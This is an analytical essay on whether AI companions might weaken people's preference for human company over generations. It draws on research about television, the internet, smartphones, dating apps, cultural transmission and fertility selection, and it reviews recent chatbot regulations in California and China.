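In Brazil, television seems to have changed what people wanted as well as how they spent the evening. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) studied the effect of Globo, the country's main soap opera producer, using the fact that it entered different markets at different times. Women in areas Globo covered had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting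 later.

The soap operas typically showed small families. La Ferrara and colleagues used their content, and the names parents gave their children, to argue that the programmes themselves mattered, not just having a television. Some viewers may have come to want fewer children, while others may have wanted fewer all along and learned from the programmes that this was acceptable, but birth records can't distinguish between these explanations.

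### The alarm about the internet

In 1995 and 1996, researchers gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reports on 169 people in 73 of these households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, had smaller social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were mainly using the internet to communicate.

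The *New York Times* put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". Most of the effects were minimal, according to the reference publisher ABC-CLIO. The average person's local social circle, for example, shrank from 24 people to 23.

*Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, analysed a further survey of the original families, carried out two to three years after they first went online. It found that most of the earlier harms had faded, leaving only the link between internet use and stress. Greater internet use had been associated with an increase in depressive symptoms in the first period, but was associated with a decrease in the second.

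The same team followed 446 people whose households had recently bought a computer or a television. Over a year in 1998 and 1999, those who used the internet more gained larger social circles and spent slightly more time face to face with friends and family. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall. Extraverts benefited most, while introverts who used the internet more tended to become lonelier.

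The team tried to run a randomised experiment, but neither the alarming finding nor the reassuring one came from it. They offered free internet access to half of the households that had bought computers and gave the others $225 instead. Within six months, 94% of the households offered free access had gone online, but so had 84% of the others, so the researchers had to abandon the comparison. A year-long trial of AI companions could easily fail in the same way, because people in the control group might start using them anyway.

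Kiesler and colleagues point to two changes that could explain the turnaround. More of people's friends and relatives had probably come online, and the internet offered more, including instant messaging and additional news. Few people in the study could email their family in 1995, but by 1998 the number of Americans with internet access at home had more than quadrupled. The researchers also couldn't rule out that users had become better at fitting the internet into their lives.

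This history is a good reason to be careful in interpreting the AI trials, most of which lasted a month or less. But the internet probably became better for friendship partly because more friends joined it. AI companions don't have that advantage, since two sisters who each get one are no more in touch than before. The harms from AI might still fade as the novelty wears off or as companies improve their products.

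### Broadband and the local committee

Later evidence from Britain is less reassuring. Most British homes got broadband through old copper telephone wires, so homes farther from the local exchange had slower connections. Engineers had laid out this network in the 1930s, when distance made no difference to a phone call. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares people who lived near an exchange with those who lived farther away, using surveys from 1997 to 2017.

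Once broadband spread, living 1.8 kilometres closer to the telephone exchange made people 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations, and 7.8% less likely to take part in groups such as volunteering associations. Before broadband, distance from the exchange hadn't been linked to changes in social life. The effect was about the same after 2010 as in the first years of mass use.

Geraci and colleagues found that broadband had no significant effect on people's relationships with friends. They conclude that it weakened "bridging" ties, which connect people across a community, but not "bonding" ties between people who know each other well.

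An earlier study in East Germany found no significant effect of internet use on social capital. Geraci and colleagues suggest that this is because Germans used the internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while the British used it more for shopping and private entertainment. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, internet access can bring people together or keep them at home, depending on how they use it.

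### Less time with friends

Over the last 20 years, as smartphones spread, Americans' average time spent socialising fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day, Pandey (2026) reports in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*. Among people aged 15 to 24, it fell from an hour to 35 minutes.

Myers and Hooper (2026) used the same national time diaries in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* to calculate a broader measure. It counts all time with a friend present outside work and class, including meals and sport.

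| Age | Minutes a day with friends, 2003 | Minutes a day with friends, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 141 | 43 | −69% |
| 20–24 | 107 | 49 | −54% |
| 25–29 | 65 | 34 | −47% |

For the youngest group, that is a fall from more than 16 hours a week to five. Much of that time seems to have gone to screens. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026) that American teenagers' leisure time on computers rose from 22 to 96 minutes a day between 2003 and 2019. Time in organised activities such as sport held up, while unplanned time together shrank.

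These trends alone don't establish cause, because other things changed over the same two decades. A trial by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which Myers and Hooper cite, provides better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned some people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those people spent more time with friends and family in person, much as people did when they gave up AI assistants.

Teenagers could have stopped meeting without losing any of their taste for it. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo show how with a simple model. Each teenager decides whether to spend free time with others in person or on the phone. If m is the share of the group on the phone, the two choices are worth:

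in person = α(1 − m) + θ

on the phone = β + δm − p

Here θ is how much a teenager likes meeting in person, and α is how much better meeting becomes when everyone else is there. β is the phone's basic appeal, δ is its extra appeal when everyone else is on it, and p is its quality-adjusted price. Each teenager who switches to the phone makes meeting in person worse and the phone better for the others, which gives them more reason to switch too.

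The table below uses the researchers' example values for the model (α = 1, β = 1.5, δ = 2). It assumes that tastes for meeting in person follow a bell curve centered on zero and stay the same throughout.

| Price of the phone | Share on the phone as the price falls | Share on the phone if the price then rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 6% | nearly 100% |
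| 1.4 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A small price cut from 1.5 to 1.4 empties the park. Raising the price back to 1.5, or even to 2.0, doesn't fill it again, because nobody wants to be the first to return. Each teenager would happily go back if the others did, but someone who looked only at time diaries would think they had stopped caring about company.

The model is simplified, since teenagers can text at lunch and meet after school. It also shows only that time with friends could fall without a change in tastes, not that tastes stayed constant. But it weakens any argument that uses the fall in time with friends alone to conclude that people want friends less.

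### The dispute over births

Some economists think smartphones have also led people to have fewer children. Births per woman of childbearing age in the United States have fallen by 22% since 2007, and the usual explanations, such as the recession and the cost of childcare, don't account for the decline well.

From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it reached less than 10%. They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% to 8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24. By these estimates, the iPhone explains between a third and a half of the fall in the national birth rate from 2007 to 2011.

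In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, Dowd (2026) objects that AT&T didn't choose its territory at random. In the counties with good coverage, 66% of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the others, and household incomes were much higher. The Great Recession began in December 2007 and the housing crash hit cities especially hard, so births might have fallen faster in the counties with good coverage even without the iPhone. Myers and Hooper gave more weight to the counties that made the best comparisons, but in one of their two methods this left the equivalent of only 77 comparison counties.

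The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Only about 12% to 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone by 2011, and Dowd points out that the early models could do little. The App Store opened in 2008, and Instagram launched only four months before AT&T's monopoly on the iPhone ended.

In a rough calculation, Myers and Hooper estimate that in areas with coverage, at least one partner owned an iPhone in about 27% of potential couples in their early twenties. They also estimate that by 2011, births in that age group were 3.7% to 10.1% lower than they would otherwise have been. If only the couples with an iPhone changed their behaviour, their births must have fallen by 14% to 37%. The effect on each couple could be smaller if phones also affected people who didn't own one, for example because a party they would have gone to never took place.

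The iPhone explanation has some support. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, had no such effect on births to young women in 2008 and 2009. Teenage births also began falling faster at about the same time in many countries, including Australia, which Hudson and Moscoso Boedo note had no recession in those years. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures. If it does, the recession is probably the better explanation. For now, it seems likely that smartphones have reduced births somewhat, especially among the young, but the claim that they caused a third or more of the early decline is too uncertain to rely on.

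The effect of phones on partnering is also disputed. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) reports that between 2003 and 2024, the share of Americans aged 25 to 44 who were married fell from 64% to 54%, and the share with no partner rose from 29% to 35%. To test whether phones were responsible, the researchers used differences in terrain, since hills make mobile coverage harder to provide. They estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowers the share of women who ever marry by 34 percentage points. An effect that large makes it more likely that hilly counties differ in some other way that the study didn't account for.

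Fewer partnerships wouldn't explain falling births in every country. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute 70% of the fall in children per American adult to fewer people being married. But they cite research from Finland in which about three quarters of the decline in first births occurred among couples already living together or married.

Other researchers put more weight on people's circumstances and state of mind. Knowledge at Wharton describes a paper by the neuroscientists Michael Platt and Peter Sterling, who blame an "epidemic of despair" driven by inequality and social isolation. Platt also thinks screens keep people from meeting partners, so the explanations overlap.

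### Dating apps and the friend who made introductions

Online dating has changed how couples meet more than any other technology. In a 2017 survey by the sociologists Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen, about 39% of heterosexual couples said they had met online, up from 22% in 2009 (Stanford News, 2019). More of them had met online than through friends.

People who once relied on friends to introduce them to a partner came to rely on apps, but they were still looking for a person. The change also made friends less useful to each other in one way, because they made fewer introductions.

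Apps may nevertheless have made lasting relationships less common. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) compared American counties in two periods. From 2002 to 2013, when people used dating websites on computers, greater use raised divorces but didn't change the number of marriages. From 2017 to 2023, when they used mobile apps, each 1% increase in use lowered marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%.

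The researchers explain this with a model of search. Someone who can see another profile with a swipe has less reason to settle for the last one. Apps also rely heavily on photographs, which are a poorer guide to whether two people would suit each other than the long questionnaires on older websites. Many more people can therefore be looking while fewer of them find someone.

An exception was apps for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. Greater use of these apps raised marriage rates, perhaps because their users had found it harder to meet partners in other ways.

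Ershov and colleagues used the popularity of online dating in counties between 20 and 100 kilometres away to separate cause from coincidence. An app is more useful when people in nearby towns are on it, so use spreads from county to county. The method fails if something else spreads the same way, such as the effects of a large employer closing, and the researchers acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions. If they are right, marriage can decline even if people want a partner as much as ever.

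Online dating also shows how quickly a stigma can fade. Ershov and colleagues cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans who thought people who dated online were desperate fell from 29% in 2005 to 21% by 2012. Rosenfeld told Stanford News in 2019 that the stigma seemed to have worn off. The stigma around AI romance could fade in the same way.

### How AI companions compare

The technologies differ in whether they connected people or took their place, and in whether old habits came back.

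| Technology | Connected people or stood in for them | What fell | Whether habits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television in Java | Stood in for them | Group activities and trust | No sign of it after about ten years of private channels |
| Early home internet | Mostly connected them | Family talk and social circles, slightly | Yes, within about three years |
| Broadband in Britain | Both | Civic activities, but not friendships | No, as of 2017 |
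| Smartphones | Both | Time with friends | No, as of the latest American figures |
| Dating apps | Connected them | Marriages, probably | Too early to tell |

None of this research shows that people came to want human company less, though Olken's finding on trust comes closest. The fall in births in Brazil concerned how many children women had, not whether they wanted a family. There is much clearer evidence that people changed their habits and how they spent their time. If AI companions follow the same pattern, people will see less of one another but still truthfully say they prefer people to AI.

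Social habits recovered most clearly with the early internet, which increasingly connected people who already knew each other. AI companions are more like television, because they provide company without another person present. But an AI that helps someone write to an old friend or find a partner is more like email or a dating app.

Part of a smartphone's appeal is that everyone else is on one, but an AI companion is about as good when nobody else has one. In the model of the teenagers, that means setting δ to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the sudden jump disappears. People move to an AI companion gradually as it improves, and move back if it gets worse. Friends could still drift apart, but they may be less likely to get stuck that way.

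AI companions differ from earlier technologies mainly in that they reply. A nurse who watched television after a bad shift in 1990 still had the story to tell the next day, whereas one who types it to ChatGPT has already told it and had a sympathetic reply. Television and broadband took up people's evenings but didn't respond to what they said. That may be why British friendships survived broadband when the committees didn't. If so, the survival of those friendships is weak evidence that others will survive AI.

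Pornography may be the closest precedent for a product that stands in for a partner. Myers told NPR's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) that pornography is the first explanation students raise for the effect of phones on births. Between 2000 and 2018, the share of Americans aged 30 to 34 who had watched an X-rated film in the past year rose from 30% to 52%, and surveys from about the same period found that young adults were having less sex. Myers and Hooper treat these trends as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it. Pornography also replaces only one part of a relationship, whereas an AI companion can offer both sexual role play and everyday conversation, such as asking how a job interview went.

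Unlike television, an AI can respond to its user, so developers can also design it to help people keep in touch with friends and family, for example by reminding a man that he hasn't called his brother since June.

A new medium can also influence what people want, as soap operas on the Globo network seem to have done in Brazil. Viewers there all saw the same families on screen, and Globo reached some towns years before others, so researchers could compare the towns. Each user of an AI companion has a different conversation, and chatbots became available almost everywhere at once. If those conversations are changing what people expect from a friend or a marriage, researchers will find it much harder to prove.

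## How the preference passes from one generation to the next

The adults in the trials of AI companions learned about friendship from other people. Children growing up now will learn some of it from machines, or from parents who confide in machines. The next generation could therefore want something different even if no adult changes their mind.

### Learning from parents, peers and the majority

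*Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), by the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman, sets out a mathematical theory of how habits and beliefs spread. Children learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults (oblique transmission) and from people their own age (horizontal transmission). If the nurse who types to ChatGPT after a bad shift has a daughter, the daughter might copy that habit, follow a teacher's advice to talk to someone she trusts, or try the companion app her best friend uses.

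A habit that children learn only from their parents changes slowly, but one teacher can influence hundreds of children, and friends can spread a habit through a school in a term. In 1982, Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues reported from a survey of Stanford students, their parents and their friends that parents had the most influence on religion and politics. A taste for human company might pass down families in the same way, or it might depend less on parents, like a taste in music.

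Learners are also selective about whom they copy. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson added this to the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People tend to copy those they admire, even in ways that have nothing to do with why they admire them. If a famous singer talked fondly about an AI partner, some fans might become curious about having one.

People also tend to follow the majority. Suppose that each young person has three role models, two of whom share a habit. Someone who copied one of the three at random would pick up the habit two times in three, but a conformist would do so more often. If p is the share of the population with the habit and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1, the share in the next generation is:

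p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With D at 0.3, conformity raises the share of people who have a habit by nearly three percentage points when 80% have it, and lowers the share by more than one point when 40% do. Conformity would therefore help preserve the preference for humans while most people visibly held it, and would weaken it once most people no longer did.

### What seems inborn and what seems learned

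Infants everywhere become attached to the people who look after them, and they do badly without them. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* describes children in Romanian orphanages in the 1970s and 1980s who had food and clothes but no nurturing relationships. Many suffered brain atrophy and long delays in development. They also had little to play with and few people to talk to, so their case alone can't show which deprivation caused the harm. A later trial in Bucharest randomly selected some children in institutions to move to foster families, and those children were much more likely than the rest to form secure attachments.

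That trial compared foster families with understaffed institutions, not with attentive machines. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave baby monkeys a choice between a wire figure that provided milk and a soft cloth one that didn't, and they spent most of their time clinging to the cloth. Monkeys raised this way later had serious trouble mating and raising young. So the need for comfort seems inborn, but an infant may be able to direct it at an object that can't meet its other needs.

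Ideas about whom people may love or marry vary much more. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, cites the historian Stephanie Coontz's finding that marrying for love is barely two centuries old. Before that, families usually chose the partner and expected a couple to respect each other, but not to love each other so intensely that they neglected their kin. Attitudes can also change within a lifetime. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021.

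Those changes all concerned which people someone could love, and a machine may be too different from a person for the comparison to hold. But they show that culture can strongly influence who can meet our inborn need for company.

### A worked example

Suppose that each child takes after their parents with probability v, and after all other influences with probability 1 − v. If p is the share of parents who prefer humans, and m is the share preferring humans among the other influences, the share in the next generation is:

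vp + (1 − v)m

If p = 0.8, v = 0.4 and m = 0.5 (illustrative numbers, not estimates), the share preferring humans falls from 0.8 to 0.62 in one generation and to 0.55 in the next, then approaches 0.5. The table shows results for other values of v and m, starting from the same share of 0.8.

| Weight of parents (v) | Other influences preferring humans (m) | After one generation | After two | Eventually |
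|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 74% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 86% | 88% | 90% |

Parents' influence affects only how fast the share changes, while the other influences determine where it ends up. If everything else children learned from stayed evenly split, even very persuasive parents would only slow the decline.

Holding m at 0.5 probably makes the fall look too fast, however. Most of a child's teachers, neighbours and friends belong to the same population as the parents, so if 80% of parents prefer humans, roughly 80% of those people probably do too. Suppose instead that only a share e of children take their attitude from outside the population, for example from an AI, and that a share c of those children end up preferring humans. The next generation's share is then:

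(1 − e)p + ec

With e at 0.1 and c at 0.5, the share falls from 80% to 77% after one generation and 74% after two. It is still about 60% after ten generations, or roughly three centuries. If adults changed their minds, the share would fall faster, because children would be copying adults with different preferences.

To replace these numbers with measured ones, researchers would have to ask parents whom they prefer to confide in, then ask their children the same question when they reach the same age. They would also need to know who else the children had learned from. Simply comparing parents and children would exaggerate v, because families also share genes and neighbourhoods. Studies of adopted children could help separate out the effect of genes. Nobody seems to have collected such data on the preference for humans.

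### What young people say now

In November 2026, Gallup and a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship and considered these their strongest friendships. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice.

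In most countries, respondents with an AI companion were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated it as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Some of that gap may come from how people in each country use rating scales, but it is wide enough to suggest that local culture matters.

Young people with none of the kinds of friendship Gallup asked about were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for age, country and how well respondents got on with their parents. A trusted adult may help a teenager make friends, though sociable teenagers may also find it easier to build trust with adults.

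Less reassuringly, young people can value their friends above anything on a phone and still turn to the phone first when they feel lonely. Six in ten often or always scroll through online content when lonely, a larger share than seek company in person. Those who scroll find it about as helpful as others find seeing someone in person.

Other surveys sound more alarming. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers research in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That standard is easy to meet, since a teenager may find almost anyone easier to confide in than a particular relative.

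A Chinese state research centre surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025, and more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). If this were a lasting wish for a fifth of Chinese children, it would be the strongest sign in any survey so far that the preference for people is eroding. But some may have been describing how they felt after a bad day at school, and their answers are weak evidence of whom they actually talk to.

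### Age or generation

Teenagers may confide in AI because of their age, because of their generation, or because people of every age are using it more this year. A person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, so even repeated surveys can't fully separate these explanations without a further assumption.

Repeated surveys can still rule out some explanations. If researchers questioned 16-year-olds in 2026 and a new group of 16-year-olds in 2036, any difference between the two groups couldn't be due to age. They could also question the first group again at 26 to see whether the habit had lasted. American time diaries already allow the first comparison for time with friends. Teenagers in 2024 spent far less time with friends than teenagers did in 2003. But that time also fell steeply among people in their late twenties, so much of the change probably wasn't specific to one generation.

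Whether teenagers keep their present tastes depends partly on when such tastes settle. The social psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin found in 1989 that Americans' political attitudes changed most in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much less afterwards. If attitudes to companionship develop in the same way, those that 17-year-olds form now could last for decades. But people also learn about relationships by having them, and many of these teenagers have not yet fallen in love or lived with a partner.

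### AI as a teacher of values

Children readily treat machines as social beings. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Most thought it had feelings and could be a friend they could trust with secrets. The 15-year-olds were less convinced than the younger children, though more than half still saw it in much the same way. Children may partly grow out of this view, at least with the robots of 2012.

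Machines can also put pressure on children. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, asked children and adults to compare the lengths of lines after hearing a group of small robots answer. When the robots gave wrong answers, children aged seven to nine made more mistakes, and about three quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'. The robots didn't sway the adults. Boyd and Richerson described the same pull of the majority, but here the majority was made up of machines. However, the study tested judgments of length rather than values, and the children may just have assumed that robots measure well.

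The best evidence on whether AI influences opinions comes from adults. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had roughly 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side, and its suggestions influenced both what they wrote and the opinion they gave afterwards.

None of these experiments tested whether an AI changes how much a child wants human friends. An AI could do so without giving an opinion on friendship. A child who spends every afternoon with a companion that never asks for a turn may come to expect the same of other children. An AI could also encourage a child's relationships with other people, by asking what happened at football practice or suggesting that the child tell a parent about a bully.

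An AI also differs from a teacher in that one company can change overnight how the AI talks to millions of children, which gives the company a lasting influence on culture. In the worked example, a company or government can reduce e by limiting how much time children spend with AI, or raise c by changing what the AI encourages them to do.

### Stigma, religion and marriage

For now, social disapproval also limits AI's influence. Cheong describes people who wear rings to mark a relationship with an AI and are nervous about telling their children. Such secrecy makes children less likely to pick up the preference, because they can copy only what they see. If 20% of adults preferred AI companions and half of them hid it, children would see 90% of adults preferring human company, rather than the actual 80%.

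However, stigma may hide less than that. The people Ash and colleagues surveyed thought others were more interested in AI romance than they themselves were, so many already suspected it was common. Stigma can also collapse quickly, as it did with online dating.

Religion could be a more lasting source of disapproval because parents pass it on so effectively. Communities with their own schools also influence what children learn from other adults and friends, although some children leave. But not all religions shun machines. A Buddhist temple in Japan has held funerals for hundreds of Sony's robot dogs.

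The law supports the norm by reserving marriage for people. Cheong writes that, apart from rare exceptions such as ghost marriage, no society has recognised marriage to a non-human, and argues that none should start, even if an AI companion were superintelligent and had real emotions. In Cheong's view, societies support marriages because marriages serve the community in return, whereas marrying an AI would tend to isolate people and make them customers of a company that profits from their loneliness.

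Cheong tests the argument on a fictional novelist, Brad, who has lived with an AI named Amer for decades. Amer helps to raise Brad's adopted nephew. As Brad's health declines, he wants Amer to have the authority to make medical decisions and look after the boy. The story shows that pressure to change the law might come from practical needs like these. A legal power narrower than marriage might meet them, although giving an AI custody of a child would also be a significant step.

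Refusing to recognise such marriages wouldn't stop people from living as Brad does. Cheong notes that civil unions in France now outnumber marriages each year, which means many human couples are content without the traditional status. Marriage law probably does more to show children which relationships adults take seriously than to prevent any particular relationship.

### Rules on companion products

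California passed its first companion chatbot law, *SB 243* (LegiScan, 2025), in October 2025. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported SB 1119, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

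The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in anyone under 18, claiming to have emotions or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. The default settings limit a child to an hour at a time and two hours a day, turn notifications off and restrict the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

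The new law also deletes the older rules for minors. Most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so the older protections may lapse six months before the new ones begin.

The time limits are generous. Americans aged 15 to 19 averaged 43 minutes a day with friends in 2024, so a teenager could spend nearly three times as long with a chatbot without breaking the two-hour daily limit. The limit applies to each company separately, so the teenager could spend another two hours on a second company's app. Brookings reports that Character.AI's users averaged 93 minutes a day in 2024, which is also under the limit. The rules on romance and emotional reliance could matter more, because they change what a child learns during that time.

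China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, come closer than California's law to protecting the preference itself. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). For users of any age, they forbid companies to induce emotional dependence that damages real relationships. Companies also may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

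Yet the journalist 郭 (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that the same Chinese government rules encourage companies to expand these products into childcare and companionship for old people. Under these rules, a Chinese child can't have a virtual grandmother but could still have an AI that helps look after them, and the child may not see much difference.

Some companies have set their own limits. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. California's new law gives other companies a reason to do the same, because most of its duties apply only to companies that let children use their products. A company that doesn't establish its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children.

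### Whether rules preserve the preference or delay a change

Most of these protections end at 18, and it is unclear how much of their effect would last. They might work like laws that keep cigarettes from teenagers, which prevent some people from ever smoking because most adult smokers started young. Or they might work like a minimum drinking age, which mostly postpones drinking, since many Americans who wait until 21 drink from then on.

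AI companions would be more like tobacco if people's tastes in company settle early, and more like alcohol if adults turn to them whenever they become lonely. The 28-day trial is some evidence for the alcohol comparison, because its adult participants changed their preferences within a month. Delaying access could still help, because a shy teenager who spends those years making friends would have someone to call when the restrictions end.

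Rules can also move users from one chatbot to another without reducing their number. ByteDance and Alibaba closed the companion features of their main chatbots on the day China's rules took effect, and Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbots then gained users. ByteDance gave its own users three months to move their data to a sister app. Some of the other chatbots, however, began checking identity documents, which may have kept children out.

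Rules on AI companions might protect people's preference for other people, but in the long run the rules also depend on that preference. California's legislature passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Nearly everyone who voted had grown up before AI companions existed. Future legislators who had an AI confidant at 15 may see less need for such a law, or they may remember those years and want a stricter one.

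## Whether differences in birth rates would restore the preference

A generation that confides in machines from childhood may want other people less than its parents did. Imas's argument about evolution gives a reason to expect that change to reverse eventually. If people who are content with an AI have fewer children, later generations will mostly descend from people who weren't content with one.

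On Patel's podcast, Imas described the objection to handing intimacy to a machine as close to what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls a moral emotion. Imas expected people who feel it to be more likely to find a mate. If their children share the objection, it becomes more common with each generation. Imas also cited the geneticist David Reich's view that natural selection is still very active in humans.

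The conclusion needs every step to hold, and each step has a different weak point.

| Step in the argument | What could break it |
|---|---|
| People differ in how willing they are to turn to an AI for intimacy | Better machines win over people who rejected earlier ones |
| Those who object more often find a partner | Many people may have both an AI companion and a spouse |
| People with partners have more children | People have children with friends or donors, or robots make childcare easier for those who accept them |
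| The children share their parents' objection | Children learn from friends, teachers and AIs as well |
| This continues for many generations | AI changes much faster than generations do |

Very little evidence supports the step about partners. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use the app mainly for companionship. Nobody seems to have followed users long enough to learn whether they have fewer children.

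Age also limits selection, because only the preferences people hold up to their thirties or early forties can have much effect on births. A widow who comes to prefer an AI at 70 has already had her children, so her new preference doesn't affect how many descendants she leaves.

### How much depends on the children who leave

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a population prefers humans and half is indifferent. Those who prefer humans have just enough children to replace themselves, a growth factor of 1.0 per generation. The indifferent have 40% fewer children, a growth factor of 0.6. That is about 1.3 children per woman, slightly more than in Italy or Japan now.

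If every child keeps the parents' view, the preference spreads quickly. The share of people who prefer humans rises from 50% to 82% in three generations, or about 90 years. By then, there are about 0.22 (0.6³) indifferent people for each person who prefers humans.

If 30% of the children of people who prefer humans become indifferent, and nobody moves the other way, the share preferring humans falls to 36% after three generations and eventually approaches 25%. This happens even though people who prefer humans still have far more children than the indifferent do.

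If k is the share of children who keep the preference, g is the growth factor of the people who hold it and b is the growth factor of the indifferent, the preference eventually settles at this share of the population:

(kg − b) / (g − b)

| Children who keep the preference | Share preferring humans after three generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 90% | 65% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
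| 70% | 36% | 25% |
| 60% | 25% | 0% |

For each further 10% of children who lose the preference, the share of people who hold it in the long run falls by 25 percentage points. The preference dies out if k times g is no higher than b, which here means retention of 60% or less. A narrower gap in births raises the retention needed. If the indifferent had only 10% fewer children, the preference would die out unless more than 90% of children kept it.

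If 70% of children whose parents prefer humans kept that preference, and one in ten children of indifferent parents adopted it, the share of people who prefer humans would settle at about 44%, compared with 25% without those converts. Some children of indifferent parents probably would adopt it, since a child who grows up with a parent absorbed in a chatbot might want nothing to do with one.

Differences in birth rates could also offset a weak influence from AI. In an earlier example, one child in ten took their attitude from an AI, half of those children preferred humans, and the share preferring humans drifted from 80% towards 50%. If the other nine in ten copied their own parents, and birth rates differed as they do here, the share would rise to about 88%. This result requires the AI to influence few children and birth rates to differ greatly, and nobody has measured either.

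A group's share of the population can grow while its numbers shrink. With 90% retention, people who prefer humans end up as three quarters of the population, but that population shrinks by a tenth each generation. For a group to grow without converts, its retention rate times its growth factor must exceed 1. If women in the group average 1.25 daughters and three quarters of those daughters keep the preference, the product is about 0.94, just short of what is needed.

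### If genes carry the preference

The two-group example works the same way whether children inherit the preference through upbringing or through genes. Genetic change is usually slower, though, because genes account for only part of the difference between people. Biologists estimate its speed with the breeder's equation, which they first used for farm animals:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the parents of the next generation are above the average, counting each parent once for every child. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If a farmer breeds only from sheep whose fleeces are a kilogram heavier than average, and heritability is 0.3, the lambs' fleeces will be only 0.3 kilograms heavier than average. The rest of the parents' advantage came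 from things like good pasture, which the lambs don't inherit.

If, for illustration, the preference for humans has a heritability of 0.3 and parents are 0.2 standard deviations above average in it, the average rises by 0.06 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, it takes about eight generations, or 250 years, to rise by half a standard deviation. If half of people would choose a human at the start, about 69% would after that rise.

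A selection differential of 0.2 is generous. It is close to the 0.25 in the two-group example, where indifferent people have 40% fewer children. With a heritability of 0.3, that difference in birth rates would raise the share preferring humans from 50% to just under 54% in the first generation, compared with 62.5% if inheritance were perfect. If indifferent people had only 10% fewer children, the preference would take more than 900 years to rise by half a standard deviation.

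Heritability can change, however. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) describes a study of Danish twins in which genes explained almost none of the variation in women's family size before birth rates began to fall, but 40% to 50% during the decline. Contraception and changing attitudes may have given people more choice, so that inborn differences in how much they wanted children began to matter.

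AI companions could have a similar effect. When the only company available was human, someone with a weak attachment to people might still marry because the alternative was living alone. If that person has a good AI companion, the weak attachment may start to affect whether they have children. This is probably the best reply to the objection that solitary people still exist even though they have always had fewer children.

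### What research on inherited family size shows

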